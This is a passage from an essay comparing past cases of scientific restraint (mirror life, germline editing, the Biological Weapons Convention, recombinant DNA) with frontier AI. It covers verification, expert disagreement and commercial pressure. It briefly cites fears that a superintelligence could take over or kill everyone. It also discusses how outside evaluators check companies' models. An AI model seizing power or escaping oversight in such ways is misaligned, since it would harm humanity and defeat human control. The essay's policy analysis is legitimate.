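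Scientists still disagree about where to stop. Ribosomes are the structures in cells that build proteins. A mirror ribosome would make mirror drugs much easier to manufacture, but it would also be a large step towards a mirror cell. Some researchers want to build one, while others want to forbid it. The evidence that mirror bacteria could evade the immune system is also incomplete. Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, told Ireland that scientists should test this next, which they can do without creating anything alive.

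Mirror life is the best evidence so far that scientists can abandon a goal of their own because of an argument, before any accident. But nobody can make it yet. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (2026), which the research organisation RAND published in November, puts it perhaps 10 to 30 years away. Holding back will be harder once a laboratory has all the parts. The field was also small and thinly funded, so few careers depended on it.

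### Germline editing

Germline editing means changing the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm so that the resulting child can pass the change on. It became practical after 2012, when researchers developed CRISPR, a cheap and fairly precise way of cutting DNA. In December 2015, the organisers of an international summit in Washington said it would be irresponsible to use edited embryos to start a pregnancy until the method was safe and society broadly agreed. Scientists could still edit embryos in the laboratory.

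In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited. He had tried to make them resistant to HIV, which their father carried. The girls did not need this, because clinics can wash the virus out of a father's sperm, and He had already done so. Several foreign scientists had known of his plans, and some objected in private, but none warned the public. Other scientists condemned him almost unanimously, and in 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

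The norm against germline editing failed because one scientist, He Jiankui, valued being first more than the approval of his field. He expected considerable fame from work that offered society very little benefit. Still, nobody has confirmed a birth from edited embryos outside his project, although many laboratories and fertility clinics could probably attempt one. A 2020 review found that 75 countries prohibited pregnancies from edited embryos and none expressly allowed them. Companies are now renewing the pressure to edit embryos. In 2025 an American start-up called Preventive said it had raised about $30 million to study whether it could do so safely.

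He Jiankui's experiment could harm three children and perhaps their descendants. A norm with one known breach in more than a decade protects people fairly well from harm on that scale. It would not be good enough for a mirror bacterium or an uncontrolled superintelligence, because a single breach could wipe out humanity.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

President Nixon ended America's biological weapons programme in November 1969 without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. His advisers doubted that such weapons were much use in battle, and America already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. They also thought it dangerous to develop a cheap weapon that poorer countries could copy. In 1972 the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and many other countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which forbids members to develop, produce or stockpile these weapons but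 has no system of inspections.

The Soviet Union then expanded its programme. From about 1973 it hid much of the work inside Biopreparat, an organisation that supposedly made medicines and vaccines and eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Leading Soviet scientists had persuaded the government that genetic engineering could produce better weapons, so the country began putting the new biology to military use at about the time Western biologists paused some of their experiments. Many Soviet officials also assumed the Americans were cheating.

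In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed infected meat, and some American experts found the story plausible. Western governments learned how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was only after one of its senior scientists defected in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak.

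The treaty partly worked. The United States kept its promise for years while its main rival, the Soviet Union, secretly broke the same promise, and the United States did not lose a war as a result. Most of Oppenheimer's committee had similarly argued in 1949 that America could safely do without the hydrogen bomb. But American leaders did not know how large the secret Soviet programme was, so nobody can tell whether they would have held back if they had known.

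### Comparing the conditions

The table compares these cases with frontier AI. Each entry is a rough judgement of the situation when people were deciding whether to hold back.

| | Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Mirror life, 2024 | Germline editing, 2018 | Biological weapons, 1972 | Frontier AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who could do it | Dozens of laboratories | Nobody yet | Many laboratories and clinics | Several governments | A few companies, mostly American |
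| Near-term prize | Scientific results; products years away | Small | Small for society, fame for the first | Small for nuclear powers | Very large, with sales already under way |
| Could others see a violation? | Often, through publication | Hardly | Not until a birth | Hardly | Data centres yes, capability hardly |
| Substitutes | Safer experiments | Good: chemical synthesis | Good in most cases: embryo testing | Good for nuclear powers | Partial: existing and narrower models |
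| Agreement on the danger | Wide agreement that it needed study | Wide | Wide | Wide | Divided |
| How far the technology had come | Working, no products | 10 to 30 years away | Working, but unsafe | Weapons in arsenals | In daily use; superintelligence not built |
| What happened | Pause held, then rules | Held so far | One known breach | America complied, Soviet Union cheated | No shared limit |

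The four cases show that agreement on the danger is not enough to make everyone hold back. Hardly anyone defended germline editing or germ warfare in public, yet He Jiankui and the Soviet government went ahead. Both could work in secret, and both wanted something that the substitutes available to others did not provide. Four cases are too few to show which condition matters most, especially since nearly all the conditions favour restraint in the case of mirror life.

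The small number of parties is the factor that most favors an agreement to hold back AI. Few companies train frontier models, so an agreement would need the cooperation of far fewer parties than Berg's moratorium, which relied on many laboratories. This advantage will shrink if other developers catch up.

Violations would be hard to detect. A large data centre is visible from outside, but an evaluator has to work inside the company to judge its models, as METR did at Anthropic. This access is much better than anything the Biological Weapons Convention provides, but it depends on the company's consent.

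Scientists agree less about the danger of AI than about the danger in any of the other cases. Their views range from that of LeCun, who expects no takeover, to that of Hubinger, who fears that AI may kill everyone within a decade. The scientists who studied mirror life were doubtful at first but came to agree after working through the biology together. A large international panel led by Yoshua Bengio has tried something similar for AI, but its reports mostly record that experts still disagree. This may be because the danger from mirror bacteria follows from facts that immunologists already accept, whereas nobody has a comparable theory of what a superintelligence would do.

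If medicine is the main reason to accept the danger of AI, as Jones's calculations suggest, society could get some of the benefit from existing models and from narrower systems that design drugs or predict protein shapes. But these are only partial substitutes, because AI companies hope to sell systems that can replace a worker at almost any task, and no narrow system can do that.

### Is AI's prize too large?

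The usual reply to Grace is that nobody gave up anything as valuable as AI. Her list does include valuable technologies, such as nuclear power and a vaccine that could have saved many lives. But no company was earning billions from human cloning when governments banned it, whereas frontier AI developers already have paying customers and investors who expect large profits. Even under the Montreal Protocol, the largest maker of CFCs had substitutes to sell.

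Grace argued in her essay that a technology likely to kill its owner has little value, however much money it might make first. This is right for anyone who thinks the danger is high enough, and it is why Kalra and colleagues can advise America to renounce mirror life even if other countries do not. It will not persuade an executive who puts the risk at 5 per cent, or one who would accept a much higher risk for a place in history. People who expect to gain a great deal need stronger evidence of danger before they stop, and the evidence about AI is still disputed.

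People can delay a technology even when it could be very valuable. In 1974, biologists paused some genetic engineering experiments for seven months without abandoning the field, and the industry that followed was worth far more than they had expected. Under current proposals for pacing AI, companies would likewise slow down rather than close.

It is harder to decide what AI companies should hold back from. The UK government's *Mirror life* summarises a January 2025 meeting at which experts discussed the need to distinguish mirror molecules from mirror organisms that can reproduce. Companies can make money on the safe side of that line, although the mirror ribosome is awkwardly close to it. AI has no such line at present. The models that companies sell to programmers also help to build the next models, and each new model both earns money and brings superintelligence closer. A rule that left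 today's products alone would have to restrict how companies use their own models in research, or how fast they improve them, and outsiders would find either much harder to check than whether a cell is alive.
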